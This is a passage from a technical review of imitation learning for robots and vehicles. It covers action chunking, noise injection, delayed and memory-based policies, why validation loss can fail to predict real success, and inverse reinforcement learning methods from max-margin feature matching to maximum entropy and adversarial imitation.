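For K = 10 and ρ = 0.8, 11 steps are enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this form, bounding the rollout error by a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The robot has to execute the whole chunk, since predicting several actions and using only the first leaves the feedback loop in place. The proof also assumes that each predicted chunk is consistent with some imagined system that the policy would keep stable, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

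If the system is unstable on its own, executing a chunk of actions without observing the state in between makes errors worse, and chunking did badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues change the training data instead. As in DART, they add random noise to the expert's commands and record the actions the expert intended. But they add noise to only half of the demonstrations, use one fixed noise level and collect the data in a single round. The bound on the clone's squared error then grows only in proportion to the horizon, provided the expert, the system and the clone are smooth and the expert can keep the system stable.

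A single round can be enough because a clone's errors enter the system through the same controls as the noise. The noise therefore pushes the system in the same directions as the clone's mistakes will, and furthest where disturbances grow most. The other half of the demonstrations must be free of noise, because a clone trained only on disturbed runs may never learn exactly what to do on the undisturbed path.

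On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which both need repeated rounds of data collection. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the clone's performance. More noise generally helped, up to a point, but an expert operating a real robot on a delicate task may not tolerate much.

### Rounded actions and controller gains

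Simchowitz and colleagues point out that when actions are rounded into bins, as in OpenVLA, the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. This can happen even though rounding makes the actions discrete, which seems to make Foster and colleagues' bound apply again. In the two-system example, rounding is enough to move x slightly away from zero, and the demonstrations don't show how to act there.

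If the robot also rounds the expert's commands while recording, the demonstrations include the small disturbances that rounding causes and the expert's responses to them. The rounded expert is a deterministic policy with finitely many actions, so the horizon-free bound applies if Π contains it. Rounding the expert's commands shifts the state, but only by a limited amount if the expert keeps the system stable. For a single command with bins of width w, the stability formula above gives a maximum shift of Cw/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.05 when C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and w = 0.01. Narrower bins reduce this shift but give the learner more boundaries to locate, and the horizon-free bound counts choosing the neighbouring bin as a complete departure from the expert.

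A robot's low-level controller also affects how errors spread. Policies for robot arms often output a target position, and a fast controller moves the arm towards it. As Zhang and colleagues note, this makes the arm stable from the policy's point of view. In a simple model, the arm covers a fraction k of the remaining distance at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(u_t - x_t).$$

The fraction k is the controller's *gain*. For a fixed series of targets, an initial error is multiplied by 1 − k at each step. After ten steps, 0.1% of it remains if k = 0.5, and 60% if k = 0.05. A higher gain therefore allows shorter chunks, but it also passes on more of the random error in the targets. If these errors are independent from step to step, the standard deviation they cause in the arm's position is 58% of their own at k = 0.5, and 16% at k = 0.05. A constant error in the target shifts the arm by the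 full amount at either gain. The better gain thus depends on whether the clone's errors mostly vary randomly from step to step or mostly persist.

### How the results fit together

Foster and colleagues' theorem still holds when the expert makes mistakes. A clone's runs approach the expert's, mistakes included, at the same rate for any horizon. The exponential factor comes from then inferring what the expert would have done without the mistakes, because that inference magnifies any error left in the clone.

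The theorem also holds for continuous actions, but it gives no useful bound when the expert is deterministic, because it relies on the clone reproducing whole runs exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning an unknown curve from n of its points. The learner's average error can fall in proportion to 1/n, yet its prediction at a new point may never be exactly right. Similarly, a clone that is always within 0.001 of the expert's steering angle but never equal to it has no run in common with the expert, so the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum of 2. The exponential lower bound instead uses the distance between the clone's actions and the expert's, which does shrink with more data, and shows how much a rollout can increase it.

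Interaction can therefore help with continuous actions even when the expert makes no mistakes. In the two-system example, a single expert label at a nonzero x would reveal the right response.

Exponential growth is a worst case and may not occur in a given continuous task. Walker2d has continuous actions, and the recordings contained the expert's exact choices, so Foster and colleagues' theorem does not explain why their clones did equally well at every horizon. Small deviations may shrink over time in that task, or the demonstrations may cover enough of the nearby states.

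## Action chunks and the gap between loss and success

Nearly every large robot policy now executes action chunks. The stability guarantee in the last section is one of several explanations for why chunking works, and in 2026 researchers tested these explanations against each other. Some of their experiments also showed that a policy's loss on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to how often the robot succeeds.

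### How a chunk works

A chunking policy takes one observation o_t and predicts the next k actions together. With log loss, each recorded moment contributes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t)$$

to the training objective. The robot carries out the first n of these actions without looking again, discards any that are left, takes a new observation and repeats. If n is 1, control is *closed-loop*, meaning that every action responds to the newest observation. If n is larger, control is partly *open-loop*, and the robot cannot react to a slipping cup until the n actions are over. The policies of Allshire and colleagues, for example, predict 30 actions at a time and run at 30 steps per second, so each chunk covers one second.

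"Diffusion Policy" and the paper that presented ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) introduced the practice in this form at about the same time in 2023. Lazzati and colleagues point out that many earlier policies had predicted several actions but executed only the first before predicting again.

Researchers usually give one of three explanations for why chunks help. The first is temporal consistency, since people move in smooth, connected sequences and a chunk keeps such a sequence together. The second is a shorter horizon. A run of 400 steps needs only 20 decisions with chunks of 20 actions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The third is representation learning, since learning to predict further ahead may give the network better internal features.

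### Acting on an old observation

The tenth action in a chunk is based on an observation nine steps old and belongs to the same plan as the previous nine actions. Lazzati and colleagues separated these two properties with a *delayed policy*, which predicts one action at every step, but always from an observation d steps old. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and chooses each action separately.

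They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, Libero-90 (90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each) and four difficult tasks from Robomimic. The table gives success rates, using the best chunk length and the best fixed delay for each row.

| Tasks | Newest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
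| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunking, so success there does not require connected actions or fewer decisions. Better features do not explain the result either. Training on whole chunks helped a policy that executed only the first action, but with a delay of five steps, a policy trained only on the action it executed did about as well as one trained on whole chunks.

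An old observation can predict a person's action better than a new one. On Libero-90, the most predictive observation was ten steps, or half a second, old. This would not happen if people acted only on what the cameras currently showed. In one task, the demonstrator moved the robot's hand to a drawer handle, paused for several steps, and then pulled. Researchers call such behaviour *non-Markovian* because it depends on more than the present observation.

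Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps, during which nothing visible changes. The recordings pair the same image with ten waits and one pull, so a policy that receives only the newest image learns to pull with probability 1/11. It pulls within its first five decisions 38% of the time, which is too early, and 15% of the time it is still waiting after 20 steps. If it always took the more probable action, it would never pull. A policy with a ten-step delay can time the pull correctly, because the old image shows how long ago the hand arrived.

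Pauses and similar habits explain only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues measured how much better a delayed policy predicted human actions on each task than a policy using the newest observation, and found little correlation between this advantage and how much chunking raised the success rate. They think old observations also reduce compounding errors, because the robot had drifted less when it made them. They prove that, in a deterministic system with limited sensitivity to small changes, an error can grow in proportion to 2^H over H steps when the policy uses the newest observation. With a chunk length or delay of k steps, the growth is at most proportional to (k + 1)^{H/k}, provided the policy predicts the expert accurately that far ahead. For H = 20 and k = 10, the first factor is about a million and the second is 121.

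On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit of chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a set of predictors that make partly different errors. During training, each recorded action appears first in one chunk, second in another, and so on, so the network learns to predict it from k different observations. To use all these predictions without executing chunks, the researchers drew a new random delay at every step and executed the action that the network had predicted for the current step from the observation that many steps earlier. On every task in the table, this performed nearly as well as chunking or better.

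One result fits the ensemble explanation less well. Ensembles often work by averaging, and averaging predictions of different ages gave a lower error than plain chunks on held-out Robomimic demonstrations. But it succeeded in only 42.2% of attempts at Tool Hang. An ensemble of separately trained networks did much better, succeeding in 87.6% of attempts at Tool Hang and 41.5% at Transport. Ensembles are therefore a promising way to improve clones, but they improve many kinds of model, so their success here is weak evidence about why chunks work.

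On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 attempts per method, policies using the newest observation did worst. A fixed delay helped but generally fell short of chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or better. These experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps per second. At 50 to 60 steps per second, delayed policies could not replace chunks unless they treated each group of five actions as one. Temporal consistency therefore matters at high rates, perhaps because people adjust their movements only 2 to 10 times a second.

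### More memory instead of longer chunks

If chunks mainly compensate for what one observation leaves out, a policy with more memory should do as well without them. Zeng and colleagues trained policies that saw two images, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them. On four simulated tasks, success peaked at an intermediate number of executed actions when the demonstrations came from humans, but executing one action at a time was best when they came from experts that acted only on what the policy could observe. For a furniture-assembly task, they then added human-like habits to the scripted expert, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up a part, and success again peaked at an intermediate number.

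The failures resembled the pause example. A robot would repeatedly line up with a table leg without grasping it, because each approach was a reasonable continuation of the last two images. A policy that executes n actions without a new observation cannot get stuck in a loop shorter than n steps.

Longer memory reduced the need for chunks. In the furniture task, with 200 human demonstrations, a policy that saw two images did best when it executed six actions at a time, while policies that saw 16 or 20 images did best with one or two. When Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human-like habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and the best two-image policy in 90.6%.

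They also tested two real tasks, one of which was to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two images, success was 50% when the robot executed two actions at a time and 75% when it executed eight. With eight images, success was 90% when it executed two actions at a time and 60% when it executed eight. More memory did not always help, as success with two actions at a time fell to 75% with 12 images. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

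Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even a policy that copied the fully observable script did best when it executed four actions at a time. How errors grow also depends on the task. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) injected a small error into one action and followed its effect in twelve manipulation tasks. The error seldom clearly shrank, and growth was common in states where the rate could be determined. Giving the policy a new observation rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Robot arms therefore often lack the stability that the control-theoretic guarantee for chunks assumes, although chunks still help them.

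### Cloning with unlimited demonstrations

Human demonstrations are expensive, so it is hard to tell whether a clone fails because of the method or because it had too little data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) therefore introduced OCBench, a set of 28 simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators designed to move like people. Each demonstrator moves smoothly, varies its speeds, grasps and strategies at random, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. One GPU can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, enough to train a policy on a constant supply of new demonstrations. Unless noted otherwise, the policies below used flow matching and executed whole chunks.

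On two tasks with fixed datasets, success generally held steady or kept rising while validation loss got worse. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss would have produced a substantially worse policy. Park and Levine considered whether the flow loss was the wrong measure. The squared distance between generated and recorded actions did track success better, but it levelled off after 200,000 training steps while success continued to rise.

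A policy can have a higher loss without driving worse. At the fork in the road, a policy that nearly always goes left has a higher log loss than one that matches the drivers' frequencies, but both avoid the divider. An overfitted network can be overconfident in the same way and still choose actions that work.

More data sometimes made the policies worse. Training on 10,000 demonstrations gave better results than training on 50,000 on one task and 30,000 on another. The differences were small but statistically significant. Less variety in the extra data might explain why 10 hours often gave better results than 100 in the driving experiments, but it cannot explain this case, because both datasets came from the same script. Larger networks, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal, so limited capacity is not a sufficient explanation. The distance between actions did not fully account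 for it either. Park and Levine's remaining hypothesis is that an overfitted policy stays in familiar situations by closely following the most similar recorded run, but they have only indirect evidence for this.

Policies that chose one action at a time from the newest state almost completely failed on two tasks, even with unlimited data. Chunks of 25 actions, or half a second, worked. Park and Levine tested two explanations:

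- *Frequent decisions let errors accumulate.* A policy with a random delay of 0 to 9 steps also decides at every step, but it performed well, though not as well as chunking. Frequent decisions are therefore not enough to explain the failure. Compounding errors may still contribute, since by Lazzati and colleagues' theorem a delay can itself reduce them.
- *The demonstrator follows a plan the policy cannot see.* When the script drew a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on the past, the gap between single actions and chunks shrank but did not close.

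Giving the policy a history of recent states lowered its flow loss and action error but could make it less successful. Overfitting cannot be the cause, because the training data were always new. The policy may have learned to copy the previous action, or the larger input may have made unfamiliar situations more likely, but Park and Levine tested neither explanation.

Zeng and colleagues found that memory helped, but their policies used images, ran at 10 to 30 steps per second instead of 50, and also learned to predict past actions during training. Neither group has determined which of these differences matters.

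OCBench also showed that policies with almost identical losses can perform very differently. Park and Levine multiplied the position coordinates in the input by 10 or by 0.1, which leaves the information unchanged. Training and validation measures were nearly the same for every version, but success rates differed substantially. On one task, they ran the policies and used the script to generate a new plan from each state the policies reached. The difference between the script's and the policy's actions in these states tracked success better than the validation error did. This supports the explanation that the networks fitted the demonstrations equally well but generalised differently beyond them.

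Network size mattered more than in earlier simulated benchmarks. Success kept improving up to about half a billion parameters, even though the policies received exact object positions and did not have to interpret images. Part of the reason may be that flow matching needs unusually large networks, since small networks did better when they predicted actions as tokens. But token-based policies also improved with size, so flow matching is not the only reason.

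### Which measures tracked real robots

Allshire and colleagues released the 3,553 hours of recordings as a dataset called ABC-130K, which contains 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, averaging about 95 seconds each. They compared network designs using a separate internal collection, and tested each design 50 times on each of three real tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright. They counted complete successes and also scored how far the robot got through each task.

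How the network processed images made a large difference. One design compressed each camera image into a single summary and averaged 47.3% progress. Giving the action network access to features from different parts of the image raised this to 58.8%. Switching from an image encoder trained to match images with text to one that preserves more spatial detail raised it to 67.5%. For policies built on a large vision-language model, however, a compressed summary worked best. These policies reached 61.4% progress with the summary and 11.7% when the action network had direct access to the model's features.

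Allshire and colleagues then compared the real success of many checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) with three offline measures. Training loss and action error on held-out demonstrations both correlated significantly with success, action error most strongly. Validation loss, here the flow-matching loss on held-out data, was not significantly correlated with success. In one model, this loss fell and then rose while the robot's progress kept improving.

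Action error is also an imperfect measure of performance. Generating actions in fewer denoising steps lowers the error without improving the robot's performance, probably because the output moves towards an average action. Comparisons of action error should therefore use the same number of denoising steps.

Simulation predicted real performance better. Across 12 checkpoints, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.85 for complete successes and 0.91 for progress. Some of these checkpoints came from the same training run, so part of the correlation may only reflect that policies improve with training in both settings. Predicting which of two fully trained policies is better would be harder.

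Rollouts also show what is going wrong, which an average error cannot. The general model never succeeded at folding a cardboard box, and 10 extra hours of demonstrations raised its score to only 24%. Allshire and colleagues watched the rollouts and saw that the model had learned the overall task but could not make the small adjustments in between. They collected human corrections, which improved the result, but training on corrections alone made the policy worse. The original demonstrations were recorded inside a cage and the corrections outside it, and the network could exploit this difference.

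*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports less favourable results for action error. In tests of four policies on a low-cost arm, neither validation loss nor held-out action error predicted success better than the number of demonstrations did. Both measures ranked the model types in the wrong order and did not predict which random seed would do better.

The main reason was that some policies never started to move the arm, much like the cars that stayed stopped, and errors on held-out demonstrations did not reveal this. Among attempts in which the arm did move, lower action error corresponded well to higher success. The paper proposes checking for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening images of held-out demonstrations and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second.

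### Errors that the loss barely counts

Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, suggests another reason why loss and success diverge. The validation loss gives little weight to errors in directions along which the demonstrations rarely vary, but a rollout can amplify those errors.

For example, suppose a controller must keep two quantities, x and y, near zero. Each new value is the old value plus the controller's action plus a random disturbance, with standard deviation 1 for x and 0.01 for y. The expert cancels the old value exactly, using the actions −x and −y. Compare two clones, each with one fault:

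| | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Action for x | −0.9x | −x |
| Action for y | −y | 0.1y |
| Squared error on the expert's states | 0.01 | 0.00012 |
| Effect in a rollout | x varies about 0.5% more | y grows by 10% per step |

Clone B's loss is about 80 times lower than Clone A's, because y is almost always tiny in the demonstrations. But after 50 steps, Clone B's typical deviation in y is about 2.6, compared with the expert's 0.01. Clone A is nearly as good as the expert.

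Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, prove that such reversals can occur in linear systems. Their method helps a network learn more evenly across directions, including those where a layer's inputs vary little. Before each update, it multiplies the layer's gradient by the inverse covariance of those inputs, which enlarges the update in the low-variance directions. A standard optimiser such as AdamW then uses the modified gradient.

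On Tool Hang and Transport, this raised success with both standard optimisers they tried, although the training loss was equal or worse. They found a similar gap in language models. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions to mathematics problems using AdamW, higher learning rates lowered the validation loss but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics. With the modified optimiser, lower validation loss generally went with higher accuracy. How well the loss predicts performance can therefore depend on the optimiser, even with the same data and network.

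### Reading a loss curve

A falling training loss shows that a network is fitting its demonstrations, while a loss that stays high points to a problem with the data, the network or the optimiser. If the design and data stay the same, the action error on held-out demonstrations can help rule out weak settings before testing on a robot. For diffusion and flow policies, a rising validation loss alone is not a reason to stop training.

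Longer training is not always better. Zeng and colleagues found that policies that take a new observation after only a few actions usually did best at earlier checkpoints. Long-memory policies did too in some tasks, and in the pill task, using the last checkpoint could lower success by as much as 40%. They saved the five checkpoints with the lowest held-out action error, tried each briefly on the robot, and ran the full test on the best one.

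Loss is least reliable for comparing policies that differ in their inputs, optimiser or type of output. A flow loss and a log loss, for instance, have different units. Loss may be more informative with very large datasets. Zeng and colleagues cite reports from two robotics companies, Generalist and Sunday, suggesting that validation loss predicts success well at scale. This fits the pattern in the NetHack clones.

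Choosing between finished policies still requires rollouts, preferably with a separate count of how often the robot starts to move. But small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The 90% success rate in the pill task came from 20 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%.

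## Inverse reinforcement learning and distribution matching

A cloned policy can fit the expert's actions closely and still fail at the task, partly because its loss doesn't measure where those actions lead. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from what the expert seems to be trying to achieve.

### The argument for learning a reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list ALVINN and "Learning to Fly" among methods that directly mimic the demonstrator. They argue that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the idea that a reward is a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" description of a task than a policy. If so, it is natural to learn the reward from the demonstrations. Writing it by hand is hard because a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle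 lane and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently weight these factors.

Learning a reward could help the motorway car when its usual route is blocked. Suppose the driver always took exit 12 to reach a hospital, and roadworks then close that exit. The clone has learned to turn off at exit 12, and no recording shows what to do when the exit is closed. A car that has learned a reward, such as −1 for each minute of travel and −1,000 for a collision, can plan a new route and leave at exit 13.

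This requires a map of the changed roads and a way to plan on it. A clone can use those too, since a route planner can give it exit 13 as its new goal, much as Codevilla and colleagues' planner issued route commands. A reward is most useful for choosing between outcomes, such as a longer route and a riskier one, and less useful for the details of keeping a lane.

The inferred reward also has to be correct. Suppose the driver always took the motorway, which took 20 minutes, instead of local roads, which took 30. The driver may dislike long journeys or may simply like motorways. If roadworks stretch the motorway trip to 45 minutes, a car with a reward for short journeys will switch to local roads, while a car with a reward for motorway driving will stay in the queue. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that a learned reward transfers only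 if it captures a stable preference, rather than something specific to one city, such as its congestion.

### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified all the rewards under which a known policy is optimal. Their analysis multiplies the value of a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state, P_a the table of transition probabilities under action a, and R the list of rewards, one for each state.

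1. If the expert acts from now on, the value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state. As an equation, V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the expert does next. The expert's action is therefore optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state, which means P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV in every state.
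3. Substituting the first result into the second gives the condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) states in this form:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

Any reward R that is the same in all states, such as zero, satisfies this condition, because it makes every policy optimal.

For example, suppose the car has two states, in its lane and off the road, and two actions. "Keep" always puts it in the lane and "swerve" always puts it off the road. The expert always chooses "keep". The condition then reduces to R(lane) ≥ R(off road), so rewards of 1 and 0 fit the expert's behaviour as well as 0 and −1,000, or 0 and 0. The demonstrations contain no information about how bad it is to leave the road, which the car would need to know if a fallen tree blocked its lane.

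To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell bounded the rewards' size and preferred those that made the expert's action better than the next best by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. Linear programming can solve this problem efficiently, but these preferences are heuristics that add no evidence about the expert.

The course notes *Inverse RL* describe a 1999 result by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policy is best. Over a long run these additions cancel, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state.

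More recordings of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity when the expert chooses better actions more often but not always. In the motorway example, one recording made during the roadworks would show which explanation was right.

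### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming for the expert's performance instead of the true reward. They describe each state by k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum w\*·φ(s), where the absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of the features over a run:

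$$\mu(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The expected total reward of π is then w\*·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

$$\big|w^*\!\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\!\cdot\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore performs about as well as the expert whatever the true weights are. For example, a driver who likes the right lane and one who only wants to avoid the cars in the other lanes may spend the same time in each lane and hit the same number of cars. A policy that matches these totals suits both drivers equally well.

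The max-margin algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

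When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert under the true reward. A person can inspect the list and pick one, or the system can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, performance falls in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

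Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed to reach this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The bound depends on the number of features but not the number of states. It is very conservative. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a total reward that falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of the largest possible total, with 95% confidence, would take about 100,000 demonstrations.

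Abbeel and Ng tested the inverse method in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square regions, a few with positive rewards. An agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts resulted in a random move. The inverse method used one feature per region and approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the alternatives needed. One alternative, "mimic the expert", repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned one rule for each region and never reached the expert's performance, because the best direction varies within a region.

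The comparison strongly favoured the inverse method. It used the regions in which the reward was constant and an exact model of how actions moved the agent, so it could plan in cells the expert had never visited. "Mimic the expert" had to learn the expert's action in each of 16,384 cells separately. A neural network trained on the expert's actions would generalise between neighbouring cells, so this test does not show how inverse reinforcement learning compares with modern behaviour cloning.

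In a second test, one of the researchers drove in a simple motorway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including trying to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style, though a person selected the final policies by inspection. In the collision-seeking style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learned policy.

The learned weights generally made sense, but the theory does not guarantee that they will. In another driving style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting those ahead. The algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight, as if the driver had wanted them.

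### Maximum entropy and the taxi study

Many different policies, or random mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. A car that changes lanes halfway through every trip has roughly the same totals as one that picks a lane at random and stays in it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's average features. This distribution expresses no preferences beyond those needed for the match. If actions have predictable effects, the probability of a path ζ is

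$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) \;=\; \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where f_ζ is the sum of the features along the path, θ is the list of reward weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with a higher reward is exponentially more likely. The expert does not have to be optimal.

Training adjusts θ to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

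$$\tilde f \;-\; \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta,$$

which is the expert's average features minus the model's. Suppose 70% of drivers take the motorway and 30% the local road, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the local road. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for each, so the gradient is 0.2 and θ rises. Training stops at θ = ln(7/3), about 0.85, where the model also predicts 70%. A large network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to count how often the model visits each road.

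Ziebart and colleagues use three routes from A to B, all with equal reward, to contrast the maximum-entropy model with one that compares only the actions available at each junction. At the first junction, one branch leads straight to B and the other later splits in two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the direct route 50% and the others 25% each, because it compares only the best route through each branch. Its probabilities also change for the journey back from B to A, where the routes branch in a different order.

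They tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded some, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

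| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest expected time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvement over fastest-time routing shows that drivers cared about more than saving time, and that one set of weights could describe their preferences for many destinations. The improvement over the action-based model was much smaller, though statistically significant. The study did not include a behaviour-cloning model that learned turns directly.

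Researchers have since applied reward inference to road networks with hundreds of millions of states, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the use of reward inference in language models.

### The same likelihood, with a different set of policies

Cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. To see this, let r(s, a) be a reward, suppose actions have predictable effects, and let s′ be the state that follows s after action a. The maximum-entropy policy comes from three equations:

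$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_r(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

V is a "soft" value that accounts for every possible continuation, not only the best. In the three-route example with all rewards at zero, the branch that splits has a soft value of ln 2 and the direct branch has a soft value of 0. The policy therefore takes the splitting branch with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3.

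Now add up the log-probabilities of the expert's actions in a run, as cloning does. The soft values cancel from one step to the next, leaving

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; V(s_1).$$

This is the logarithm of the path probability that Ziebart and colleagues use, with Z = e^{V(s₁)}. Both methods therefore minimise the same log loss, but over different sets of policies. Cloning adjusts action probabilities directly, while inverse reinforcement learning adjusts a reward that, together with the environment's dynamics, determines the action probabilities in every state, including states the expert never visited.

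*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the equivalence in general form. It compares maximum likelihood with a standard version of inverse reinforcement learning called *min-max*, which looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. If the two methods use the same set of rewards, they always agree given unlimited data. With finite data, they agree if actions have predictable effects. Otherwise they differ by a term that measures how lucky the expert was in the recorded runs. This term averages to zero over all possible runs but not over a finite sample. It makes the maximum-likelihood problem hard to optimise in general, whereas the min-max problem remains convex.

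Their result also works in the other direction. If the reward is log π̂(a | s) for any clone π̂, the soft value of every state is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. The policy for this reward is therefore the clone itself, however the world responds to actions. If the roads change and the car plans again with this reward, it behaves exactly as before. Learning a reward is not enough to make behaviour transferable. Behaviour transferred in the closed-exit example because the reward was restricted to a few outcomes, such as time and collisions, that mean the same on any road.

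A reward of this kind can be good enough if the environment doesn't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under its model of the expert, such a reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. Exact recovery matters to people, such as economists, who want to interpret the reward or predict behaviour under changed conditions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* advises against using a clone to judge whether a transport policy makes people better off.

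### Generative adversarial imitation

The methods above solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward, which is slow in large environments. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether a learner needs to recover a reward first if the aim is only to act like the expert.

Their derivation uses the *occupancy measure* ρ_π(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. If c(s, a) is a cost, or negative reward, the expected total cost is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)c(s, a) over all states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the cost then solves

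$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{-H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)\Big\},$$

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and H(π), here, is the policy's entropy. The inner minimisation finds the best policy for a cost, and the outer maximisation finds the cost that most favours the expert over that policy.

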